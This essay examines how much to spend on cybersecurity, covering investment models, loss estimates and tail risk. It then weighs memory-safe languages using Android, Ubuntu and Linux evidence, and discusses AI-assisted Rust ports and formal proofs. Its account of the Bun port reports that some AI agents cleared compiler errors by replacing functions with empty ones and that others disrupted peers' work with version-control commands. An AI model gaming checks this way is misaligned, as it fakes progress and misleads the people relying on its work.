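The predicted disaster did not happen. Odlyzko (2010), in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, had already compared its absence to the dog that does not bark in a Sherlock Holmes story. The 2019 essay, which Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019) excerpts at length, asks whether any cyber disaster has hurt a large population nearly as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. It also says that ordinary bugs and operators' mistakes, not attacks, caused most of the prominent computer disasters. The faulty CrowdStrike update of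 2024 is a later example of such a mistake.

Odlyzko concludes that the "bean counters", the accountants and managers whom engineers accused of neglecting security, had judged the risk about right. He writes that they understood the basic issues better than the technologists did, though they seldom explained them well (quoted in Improbable Research, *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world*, 2019).

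The 2010 paper explains that insecure systems can be good enough because laws, banks, paper records and people who know one another limit what an attacker gains. Anyone can forge a signature on a fax, yet businesses relied on faxed signatures for decades because a fax usually came with phone calls, meetings and bank transfers that a forger would also have to fake. Attackers also make mistakes. The creators of Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, let it escape from the plant it was meant for.

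Odlyzko claims less than the essay's title suggests. He calls past spending "good enough" rather than optimal, and he expects a "digital Pearl Harbor" will almost surely happen one day. He also told *Communications of the ACM* that companies that had lost large databases of personal information now saw they had been wrong to invest so little.

Society may avoid catastrophe and still spend too little on security, if another dollar of protection would prevent more than a dollar of harm. Google's bounds checks, for example, may well have been worth adding years earlier, however small the danger of a catastrophe. Showing that low investment was reasonable therefore requires comparing the cost of each measure with the losses it would prevent.

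### What security advice costs its users

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ordinary computer users who ignore experts' security advice are often weighing the costs correctly.

Phishing, in which criminals trick people into typing their passwords into a fake website, cost Americans about $60 million a year at the time by his estimate, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. Experts told users to protect themselves by inspecting web addresses. If every user spent one minute a day on this, and their time was worth $14.50 an hour (twice the minimum wage), the precaution would cost $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the loss it was meant to prevent. Banks also refunded most victims, so many users had almost nothing to gain.

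Herley traced the experts' mistake to their habit of describing the worst case. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing in a year, so the harm to a victim was about 270 times the harm to an average user. The average harm is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether the daily effort is worthwhile. Herley still wrote that much of the advice was beneficial. He also admitted that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeeded, which weakens both his calculations and the experts'.

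The argument is harder to apply to programmers, because their effort protects other people. Suppose 100 engineers, at $200,000 each, spend a year removing a class of flaw, and this saves each of those 180 million users one minute a year. The work costs $20 million, and at Herley's rate the time saved is worth $43.5 million in the first year alone. His reasoning supports moving the burden of security from users to programmers, as a memory-safe language does.

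### How much a company should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, put the company's decision into a formula. Let *L* be the loss from a breach, already multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one, and let *v* be the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the company spends nothing more on security, its expected loss is *vL*. Spending an extra amount *z* lowers the probability of success to *S*(*z*, *v*). For one class of cases, they assumed

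*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β,

where α and β measure how well the spending works. If α is 0.00001 and β is 1, the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, while the second only cuts it from a half to a third of its original value.

The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Solving for that point gives the best amount:

*z*\* = [(*v*βα*L*)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α.

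A company with *L* = $10 million and *v* = 0.2 has an expected loss of $2 million. Then *v*βα*L* is 20, its square root is about 4.47, and the best amount to invest is about $347,000.

| Extra spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| $347,000 | 4.5% | $447,000 | $794,000 |
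| $736,000 | 2.4% | $239,000 | $975,000 |
| $900,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $1,100,000 |

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for this class of functions and for one other, the best amount to spend never exceeds *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss. Here that maximum is $736,000, and this company should spend less than half of it. In the other class, very vulnerable information becomes so expensive to protect that the best choice can be to spend nothing on it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that mathematicians have since extended the 37% rule to many more functions, and that other researchers have found functions for which it fails.

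The rule gives the sceptics a reasonable argument. A manager who leaves a 4.5% chance of a $10 million loss may have spent the right amount on security, even if they look negligent after a breach.

Gordon and Loeb assume that even a small sum buys some security, but a team that moves to Rust has to pay for training and new tools before it gets any benefit. In the example, the best level of spending leaves the company about $1.2 million better off than spending nothing, so the company should not start the move if these initial costs exceed that amount. This is a form of the switching-cost argument, and it doesn't apply to measures with almost no initial cost, such as turning on the stack canary.

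### Adding other people's losses

Suppose the same breach would also cost other people $40 million. The company still does best by spending $347,000. If everyone's losses are counted, *L* is $50 million, *v*βα*L* is 100, and the best amount to spend is $900,000.

Spending the larger sum would leave the company about $306,000 worse off, even after counting the reduction in its own losses, but would cut other people's expected losses by about $989,000. The best level of spending is only 2.6 times as high although the total loss is five times as large, because each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before.

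A sceptic and a market critic can agree on every figure in this example. The sceptic emphasises that the manager served the shareholders well, while the critic objects that society got little more than a third of the security it should have had. The White House Council of Economic Advisers combined the two positions when it wrote in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that harm to outsiders "may lead to rational underinvestment" by private companies.

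Odlyzko goes beyond the manager's duty to shareholders and claims that the world as a whole has done well. This amounts to saying that the $40 million figure is usually much smaller in practice, which only data on total losses can settle.

### Estimates of total losses

The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, or roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of national output. Many published totals rest on weaker evidence. In 2011 Herley and Dinei Florêncio showed how easily one wrong answer can distort a survey of victims. If a survey of 1,000 people represents 200 million, one person who wrongly reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

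Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre for 2024, a figure that leaves out victims who didn't file a complaint. More than four-fifths of the reported losses came from fraud. Most fraudsters deceive people and don't need a software flaw, so safer languages would have prevented little of that loss.

In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) tried to list every cyber catastrophe since 1998. He defined a catastrophe as an event that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in today's money, and he found 24. His 93 cost estimates came from 20 sources, many of them popular articles of the "worst viruses ever" kind, and ten events had only one figure, which everyone repeated. The usual figure for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, is $10 billion and comes from the White House. Johansmeyer once put it at $8 billion in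 an off-the-cuff remark at a conference.

The cost of even recent events is hard to estimate. Johansmeyer told War on the Rocks that four catastrophes of 2023 and 2024, including the CrowdStrike failure, had together cost $8–10 billion. In a later version of the data, the CrowdStrike failure is the most expensive of the four at $1.7 billion, which would put their total at no more than $6.8 billion. But Delta alone claimed $500 million in losses from the CrowdStrike failure, nearly 30% of that worldwide figure, which suggests that $1.7 billion is too low.

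These errors are large, but not nearly large enough to overturn Odlyzko's comparison. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* attributes $40 billion in losses over 26 years to events involving governments, or about $1.5 billion a year, while single hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion.

Although the world has come to depend more on computers, 82% of the losses on Johansmeyer's list fell between 1998 and 2004. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) describes the years since as a long period of limited economic impact, though it concedes that the early estimates are debatable. A sceptic can take the decline as proof that the danger was exaggerated. But Microsoft made its secure development practices compulsory in 2004, and other companies followed, so losses may have fallen because companies gave up the low investment that sceptics defend.

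Another comparison that sceptics like has the same problem. The security technologist Schneier (2019) summarised a study which found that the world spends more on defending against cybercrime than it loses to it. That spending would be wasteful if losses would stay the same without it, but nobody knows how large they would be.

### Losses that nobody counts

Johansmeyer's list leaves out attacks on a single organisation, so it omits the Equifax breach. If each of that breach's 143 million victims spent one hour checking accounts and changing passwords, their time would be worth about $2.1 billion at Herley's $14.50 an hour, more than the estimate for CrowdStrike. Herley used the value of users' time to show that precautions cost too much, but the same method shows that breaches cost more than the published totals. At a recent workshop on security economics, according to net.wars' *The Sutton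 effect*, three researchers from the University of Michigan called such burdens, including years of worry about where the data has gone, the "social cost" of a breach.

Espionage could be causing large losses without anything that looks like a disaster, because some thefts go unnoticed. A spy who copies a new engine's design leaves the original in place, and the owner may never connect a competitor's later success with the intrusion. Odlyzko says less about espionage than about privacy, where he reasonably argues that companies deliberately collect and share far more personal information than intruders steal.

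### Rare and very large losses

Insurers worry most about an event larger than any so far. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, estimated how often one might occur. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit several organisations. Most were small (the "kittens" of the title). Events with ten times as many victims were about 5.5 times as rare.

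If that pattern holds for events larger than those in the data, an event costing $200 billion should occur about once every 206 years. Henderson and colleagues consider this reassuring, because five natural disasters have each cost more than $100 billion in the past 20 years and insurers survived them all.

The estimate supports Odlyzko, but it also shows that his main piece of evidence can prove little. If a $200 billion event happens on average once in 206 years, there is an 87% chance of seeing none in 28 years, the time since the start of Johansmeyer's list. If it happens once in 50 years, the chance is still 57%. Going 28 years without such an event would not be surprising in either case, but the expected loss would be $1 billion a year in the first and $4 billion a year in the second.

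Henderson and colleagues' estimate has a wide margin of error. When they repeated the calculation on random resamples of their data, the standard deviation was 621 years, three times the estimate. Their method also predicts one $10 billion event in 28 years, but the historical list has nine, most of them from the early period, which has the least reliable figures.

The average loss may also have no finite value. If events ten times as large are only 5.5 times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds about 1.8 times as much expected loss as the step before. The total then grows without limit, and most of it comes from events that nobody has yet seen. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites earlier studies that found even heavier tails in cyber losses. In practice something must limit the damage, if only the size of the world economy, and Henderson and colleagues could not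 rule out distributions in which very large events are much rarer. People also act to limit the damage, as in 2017, when companies that NotPetya had not yet reached switched off their computers.

Gordon and Loeb foresaw the difficulty and excluded catastrophic losses from their model. Without a reliable figure for *vL*, a manager can't calculate 37% of it. Managers also have little reason to include the largest losses, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm has an expected cost of $100 million to society, but only $10 million to the shareholders of a company worth $1 billion.

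### If attacks become cheap

A history of few attacks predicts future risk reliably only if attackers keep behaving as they did. Gordon and Loeb treat the probability of an attack as fixed, but real attackers choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against rewards. In its model, the defender needs to spend more than Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends over a broad range of starting conditions, sometimes nearly as much as the whole potential loss.

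Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepted Odlyzko's description of the past but worried that it would stop being true as computers gained control of physical things, because a flaw could then kill people as well as expose data. The past would also be a poor guide if attacks became easier, and AI systems that find and exploit flaws may already be making them easier.

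*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models how a defender should respond to such a fall. When an attack costs the attacker 4 units or more, the existing defences deter it, so the defender should buy nothing extra. At a cost of 0.25, the defender should pay both to find flaws sooner and to respond to intrusions faster. The units are arbitrary and the model is simple, but it shows how a policy of spending little can be right for decades and then become wrong. The defender can't see this change coming from its own record, which stays clean as long as attacks are too expensive to attempt.

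When attacks are cheaper still, at 0.125, all the extra money in the model goes to response. This fits Odlyzko's long-standing recommendation to rely on backups and quick recovery rather than try to build perfectly secure systems. A company can also buy these fairly quickly once it sees the danger growing, but it cannot change programming languages that fast. After four years, Rust still makes up only a tiny share of the Linux kernel.

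## How much harm memory-safe languages prevent

The slow adoption of memory-safe languages would be easy to explain if they prevented little harm. Odlyzko's case for low spending is based on society's total losses, which don't show how much changing languages reduces a single product's risk. The best evidence on that comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Its developers have used both memory-safe and memory-unsafe languages for years, and Google tracks the causes of Android's vulnerabilities.

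### Android from 2019 to 2025

Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, at first mainly Java and Kotlin and later also Rust, while leaving most of the existing C and C++ in place. Google reported in September 2024 that memory-safety flaws had since fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24%. A year later, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time.

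The memory-safety share of vulnerabilities can also fall because other flaws become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. The 2022 figures below come from a post Google published in December 2022.

| Year | Share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety vulnerabilities |
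|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected) |
| 2025 | Under 20% | – |

These figures imply that Android's vulnerabilities of all kinds fell by about half, from about 293 in 2019 to 150 in 2024. Memory-safety flaws fell by 84%, while other flaws rose from about 70 to 114, perhaps because Android grew.

Rust cannot have caused all of this decline. Vander Stoep's data show little new Rust in Google's own Android code before 2023, and the share had already dropped by more than half by then. Much of the other new code was in Java and Kotlin, and Google was also making its C and C++ safer, so the early years are better evidence for memory-safe languages in general than for Rust.

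Totals may have changed a great deal since 2024. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single monthly update that fixed more flaws than the implied total for all of 2024. However, monthly updates also include fixes from chip makers, which Google's yearly counts may leave out.

### Why the old code could stay

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. The number of flaws could fall anyway because most flaws are in new or recently changed code. As code ages, people find its flaws and fix them. Google describes this with an exponential curve:

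flaws per line at age *a* = flaws per line in new code × e^(−*a*/λ),

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. In Android and Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, λ is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Alexopoulos and colleagues, whose 2022 study of open-source projects Google cites, found longer lifetimes, which reduce the difference to 3.4 times.

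Google used this curve to simulate a gradual switch to memory-safe languages. In the simulation, the code base doubles every six years, a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, and the team takes ten years to switch its new code and doesn't rewrite the old code. The table applies these assumptions to a code base that starts entirely memory-unsafe, with the switch half complete after five years. Every quantity starts at 100.

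| Year | All code | Memory-unsafe code | Memory-safety flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 126 | 125 | 124 |
| 4 | 159 | 154 | 143 |
| 6 | 200 | 174 | 124 |
| 8 | 252 | 181 | 75 |
| 10 | 317 | 182 | 37 |

After ten years, the team has 82% more unsafe code but 63% fewer flaws. If it had kept writing everything in C++, the number of flaws would have reached 317. However, flaws increase for about the first four years after the switch, so a manager who judged it early might conclude that it had failed. Android's count fell sooner, possibly because of parallel work on its C and C++ code.

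Under the same assumptions, a full rewrite would add little security. At the start, the half of the code that is more than six years old contains less than 5% of the flaws, or about 12% with the longer lifetimes from open-source projects. Much of the effort in the hypothetical rewrite of MySQL would therefore go to the code that needs it least. This weakens the switching-cost explanation, because a team can get most of the security benefit without a full rewrite, which is the largest switching cost.

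The curve describes only the flaws people find. Old code may look safe partly because few people examine it, and AI tools that search it thoroughly could change the pattern.

### How large the gap between the languages is

Sarnacki quoted a comparison of 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of C and C++ with 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines.

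One flaw is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If flaws occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 0.025 to 5.6. Over 5 million lines, that is 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. The rate in C and C++ is about 900 times even the upper end of that range.

A more serious problem is that much of Android's Rust is recent, so people may not have found all its flaws yet. If the code had been in use for only one year on average, and its flaws lasted as long as those in C++, people would have found about a third of them, and the true number would be about three times the number found.

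The figure for C and C++ may also be too high for a fair comparison. In its 2022 post, Google reported a density of more than one flaw per thousand lines for "many" of Android's components, including media, Bluetooth and NFC, which handle data from strangers. The average for the whole system is almost certainly lower. If Android had 20 million lines of C and C++, that density would mean 20,000 flaws, or about 90 years' worth at the 2019 rate. The last row of the table is based on an assumed average of a tenth of Google's figure.

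| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | C and C++ flaws per million lines | Rust flaws per million lines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's estimates | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5,000-fold |
| Rust's true rate is at the top of the range | 1,000 | 1.1 | 900-fold |
| People have found only a third of Rust's flaws | 1,000 | 3.3 | 300-fold |
| The C and C++ average is a tenth as high | 100 | 3.3 | 30-fold |

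The last row combines several pessimistic guesses, and even then Rust would prevent about 97% of memory-safety flaws. In that case, a C++ that met Sutter's 98% target would be roughly as safe as Rust. In every other row, that C++ would be much less safe than Rust.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks, which critics of Rust often point to. Google knows of one memory-safety flaw in those lines. They would contain about 200 at the density Google reports for C and C++, and 20 at a tenth of that density. Vander Stoep suggests that there are fewer flaws because reviewers examine these blocks more closely, and because an unsafe block turns off fewer of the compiler's checks than people think.

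### The overflow that Android nearly shipped

The one known flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow caused by unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes images. Google fixed it before it reached a public release.

Attackers could not have exploited the overflow in CrabbyAVIF on most phones anyway, because of Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, the part of the system that gives programs memory. When a program requests a large block, Scudo places a guard page on each side, a stretch of memory that the processor blocks programs from reading or writing. The overflow was linear, meaning it wrote one byte after another past the end of its buffer, so it would have hit the guard page and crashed the program before reaching any other data.

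The crash also helped Google find the bug, although the crash report did not show that an overflow had caused it, which delayed the response. Scudo is not compulsory for phone makers, so some devices would have lacked this protection. Guard pages also cannot stop a write that jumps over them. The case supports keeping mitigations such as Scudo or memory tagging after a move to Rust, since a team that relied on the compiler alone would have had no protection against this overflow.

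### Fewer withdrawn changes

Switching to Rust might still be a poor investment if it slowed developers down. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android developers at Google, many of whom write both languages. The team withdrew accepted medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review.

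A team notices when it has to withdraw less of its work, so these savings aren't the kind of unseen benefit that developers are said to ignore. On this evidence, Rust offers experienced teams the kind of everyday advantage that helped Java spread.

Readers of Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, raised two good objections. Developers may choose Rust for parts they already understand well, which would cause less trouble in any language. Changes to C++ may also more often involve old, tangled code, where any edit is riskier. Vander Stoep's comparison controls for the size of a change but not for the age or difficulty of the surrounding code.

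One reader replied that if only the easy parts had moved to safer languages, the hard parts would have kept producing memory-safety flaws, and the share of such flaws would have fallen more slowly than the share of new unsafe code. In Google's data, the two shares fell together. The reply is reasonable for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't explain why the team withdrew fewer Rust changes. In a fair test, similar developers would build the same new component in both languages.

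### The audit of Ubuntu's Rust tools

A memory-safe language doesn't prevent every flaw, as the Rust versions of Ubuntu's basic commands show. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, hired the security firm Zellic to examine them before a long-term support release. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, Zellic found 113 issues in two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026. Coopersmith (2026), in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, quotes the ratings for the 73 issues from the first round: seven critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low.

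Of the 113 issues, 44 received a CVE number, an identifier in the public register of vulnerabilities. The heise online article *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0* reports that the developers told users none of the 44 was a classic memory error.

The largest group involved files that an attacker could swap at the right moment. The `install` command, for example, puts a new version of a file in place. The Rust implementation deleted the old file and then created a new one with the same name. Between these steps, an attacker who could write to that directory could create a symbolic link with that name, pointing to another file. If an administrator was running the command, it would follow the link and overwrite a file that the attacker had no permission to change, such as the system's list of scrambled passwords. The compiler does not catch this flaw because both steps use only valid memory.

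corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* points out that this mistake is in some ways easier to make in Rust than in C. The most convenient functions in Rust's standard library look up a file by name every time, while C programmers more often open a file once and keep working with the open file.

The worst flaw was in `chroot`, which confines a program to one directory. The Rust version entered the directory before looking up the user's name, and that lookup could load program code from inside the directory. An attacker who had planted a file there could run code with full administrator rights. Another flaw was in `kill`. The C version reads the 1 in `kill -1` as a signal number and requires the user to specify which process should receive it, but the Rust version tried to stop every process the user could see.

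Canonical kept the C versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of such problems. Funk (2026) reported in *uutils coreutils CVEs* that three of the flaws were present in a fully updated copy of that release. Funk contributes to the C versions, but published commands that let anyone check the result. The Rust developers fixed many of the remaining flaws in their next version.

The C tools are about 40 years old, and their developers have had time to find most mistakes of this kind. Anyone who rewrites the tools, in any language, has to learn to avoid the same mistakes again. The audit is therefore a stronger argument against replacing mature programs than against using Rust for new ones, and it is consistent with Google's decision to leave old code alone.

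Despite their age, the C versions have still had memory errors, though. corrode lists several that their developers have fixed since 2021, including a buffer overflow in `pwd` in 2026. NixOS, another Linux distribution, lists one in `unexpand`, where a multiplication produces a number too large to store. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. A Rust programmer could make the same arithmetic mistake, but a bounds check would halt the program at the first attempt to write outside the buffer.

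corrode found no memory errors in the Rust versions over a comparable period of development. A commenter on the site of Brian Lovin disputed this and linked to a security advisory. Zellic examined only the Rust tools, so its count cannot show which set is safer overall.

### Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman on kernel flaws

Linus Torvalds and Greg Kroah-Hartman, two leading Linux developers, gave very different impressions of Rust's value at a conference in Mumbai in June 2026. Torvalds said that "Rust fixes a few easy bugs that you can make in C" but does not fix logic errors, as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on Rust, C, Bugs, and AI Patch-Checking Tools*. He said that some of the kernel's most prominent recent bugs had been logic errors, and that Rust's guarantees end wherever Rust code calls C. Kroah-Hartman said that Rust would have caught about 80% of the kernel's vulnerabilities from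 the past 25 years, according to Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*.

The 80% figure partly depends on work that was unfinished when Kroah-Hartman presented it in May. It's FOSS's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* (2026) reports that about 60% would disappear because Rust already helps with the common mistakes of ignoring an error that a function reports and forgetting to release a lock, which reserves shared data for one part of the program at a time. The rest depends on a new Rust type, not yet part of the kernel at the time, that marks data from users and devices as untrusted until the program has checked it.

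Rust also helps prevent programmers from ignoring errors or forgetting to release locks, mistakes that need not involve invalid memory. A Rust function returns its result and any error as a single value, so the programmer cannot use the result without dealing with the error. Rust releases a lock automatically when the variable that holds it goes out of scope. Counting only memory errors would therefore understate what Rust prevents. Bounds checks or garbage collection in an older language would not prevent these other mistakes.

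The two views are compatible because Kroah-Hartman was counting all vulnerabilities and Torvalds was talking about the most prominent ones. The kernel's developers give a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security, about 13 a day. Preventing 60% of these vulnerabilities would mean about 2,800 fewer a year and much less work for maintainers, but attackers would never have used most of them. The 80% figure is an expert's estimate, not the result of a published classification.

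The kernel hasn't used Rust long enough to show how much harm it prevents. LWN's *Quotes of the week* reproduces Kroah-Hartman's December 2025 announcement of the first CVE number for Rust code in the kernel. That flaw could only cause a crash, and C code received 159 CVE numbers the same day. But Rust made up well under 1% of the kernel, so one flaw in 160 is no evidence that Rust code has a lower rate of flaws than C.

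### The flaws that attackers use

Advocates of memory safety often say that memory errors cause 70% of vulnerabilities. The figure became widely known in February 2019, when Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, told a conference that memory errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year. In 2020, the Chromium project found the same share among its 912 most serious flaws since 2015. This share is the norm for large products in C and C++, though Google's 2024 post calls it the industry norm. A company that writes its software in Java would find a much smaller share.

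Harm depends on which flaws attackers use, and the share of those flaws that are memory errors varies with the target. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies such attacks, counted 58 flaws that attackers were using in 2021 before a fix was available. Of these, 39, or 67%, were memory errors. Most of the 58 were in browsers, phones and operating systems. *Rust Won't Save Us*, an analysis by the security company Horizon3.ai, covered serious flaws from 2023 in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which includes a lot of business software and network equipment. About a fifth of those flaws were memory errors.

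Among the best-known attacks, Slammer, WannaCry and Heartbleed relied on memory errors, but the Equifax breach exploited a flaw in a library written in Java, a memory-safe language.

Preventing 67% of the flaws that attackers use would stop fewer than 67% of their attacks, since some attackers would switch to other flaws. Google argues that those other flaws are worse for attackers, because in its experience memory errors tend to be more severe, easier to reach remotely and useful for more purposes. An attacker who can write to memory can often get around several other defences, whereas a logic error usually allows only one specific misuse. Nobody has measured how many attackers give up when memory errors become scarce.

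For phones, browsers and operating systems, the benefit is probably large, and the long delay needs an explanation. A company that runs a web shop in Java, which is already memory-safe, has little to gain from changing languages, but it depends on the makers of the operating systems and browsers its software relies on to change theirs.

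## Whether AI has made rewriting cheap and delay costly

Companies that make operating systems and browsers have had good reason to put off leaving C and C++, because rewriting the code took years of skilled work and attackers needed skilled people to find each flaw. AI systems now do both jobs much more cheaply, so companies can switch more easily and take a greater risk by waiting.

### How a program turns C into Rust

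A translator can convert C to Rust without working out what the C code is for. C2Rust, a tool from the companies Galois and Immunant, replaces each C construct with Rust that does the same thing to the same bytes. Slightly tidied, its version of `greet` would look like this:

```rust
unsafe fn greet(input: *const c_char) {
    let mut name: [c_char; 16] = [0; 16];
    strcpy(name.as_mut_ptr(), input);
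    printf(c"Hello, %s\n".as_ptr(), name.as_ptr());
}
```

A 24-character input overflows the buffer here, as it does in C. The code uses raw pointers, which hold an address but no length or owner. The Rust compiler cannot check them, so the translator has to mark the whole function unsafe. A literal translation adds little security until somebody rewrites the unsafe parts.

Safe Rust requires information that C code doesn't record. The declaration `const char *input` doesn't tell a translator how long the text is, who will free it, or whether another part of the program might change it in the meantime. The translator has to infer all this from the rest of the program. A person who knew the answers might write:

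```rust
fn greet(input: &str) {
    println!("Hello, {input}");
}
```

This version has no fixed buffer to overflow. It also behaves differently, because a Rust `&str` must be valid Unicode. A caller with a name in an older encoding has to convert it first, whereas the C function printed the bytes as they were.

Language models can guess a programmer's intentions from names, comments and common habits, which fixed translation rules ignore. But the models also make mistakes that look correct. TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2024, combines language models with conventional program analysis. It aims to produce Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust programmer would write, which is much harder than producing Rust that merely compiles.

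Teams mostly decide whether to accept a port by running the old program's tests on the new one. This is easiest when the tests run the program from outside, as a user would. Teams may also have to rewrite tests that call internal C functions, and a failure could then come from a bug in either the new program or the test.

### Bun's eleven days

The best-documented AI port is of Bun, a JavaScript system whose developers replaced 535,496 lines of Zig with Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how one engineer did most of the work in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so the account comes from an interested party. But the code is public, and Willison, an independent programmer, found the Rust version running inside a released Anthropic product.

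Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Claude agents then traced every field of every data structure to work out how long its contents had to stay valid, which the Zig code, like C, didn't record. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the 1,448 files. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections.

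The first full draft did not compile. The agents sorted about 16,000 compiler errors by component and used them as a to-do list. Some agents ran version-control commands that interfered with other agents' work, and others got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty ones. Sumner dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions.

One mistake was in Rust code that called a C library. The code asked the library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later. But Rust would automatically free the connection's memory at the end of the block, before the library had finished using it. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent caught the error.

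Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version unchanged. Willison (2026) called this crucial because it let the agents check their own work. The suite makes more than a million checks on each main platform, and Sumner merged the port only when all of them passed. Even so, users and developers found 19 regressions by July. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust drops `debug_assert!` from release builds, including any code inside it that the program needs. Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19, and that the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

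About 4% of the new Rust code is in unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that call C libraries or handle pointers from C++. The share is the same in Android, but Bun still contains a large JavaScript engine written in C++.

The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. At that rate, the hypothetical $37 million rewrite of MySQL would cost about $1.25 million. If it saved $5 million a year in testing and patching, it would pay for itself in three months instead of seven years. But MySQL may have weaker tests than Bun, and the 31 cents excludes staff time and the 11 rounds of security review that followed Bun's port. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to port Bun by hand. At $200,000 each, they would have cost $600,000, less than four times the cost of the model use, which suggests a smaller saving than in the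 MySQL example. The time saved mattered more to the team, which would not have stopped fixing bugs and adding features for a year.

### Plans for much larger ports

In December 2025, Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote in a job advertisement that the goal was to eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030. He set a target of one million lines per engineer per month. When news sites took this for a plan to rewrite Windows, Hunt added a correction saying that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust and that the team was researching tools for moving code between languages.

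Five months later, Bun's port proceeded at about 1.5 million lines a month with one engineer in charge, so Hunt's target is realistic for a program with excellent tests. Windows would be much harder, because other companies' drivers and applications rely on details of its behaviour that Microsoft's tests may not cover.

"The Great Refactor", a 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, asks for $100 million to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust by 2030. That is a dollar a line, about three times what Bun's model use cost per line. The difference would have to pay for writing missing tests and maintaining the translated code. Many of the libraries are maintained by volunteers who know C, and the dispute over Rust in Linux showed that such maintainers can object when others add code in a language they did not choose.

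### Proofs for code that stays in C

Formal verification could make old code safer without translating it. Engineers specify mathematically what a program must do, then prove that it does so for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Verification used to be extremely slow. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

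Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because if a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

The prediction came true within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, each of which exercises part of a library, and turned each test into a claim that the program finishes normally without a memory error on every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that there were 239 tests and that the proofs cover inputs of up to 64 MB. No fuzzer could try all of these inputs, since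 there are 18 quintillion different inputs of eight bytes alone.

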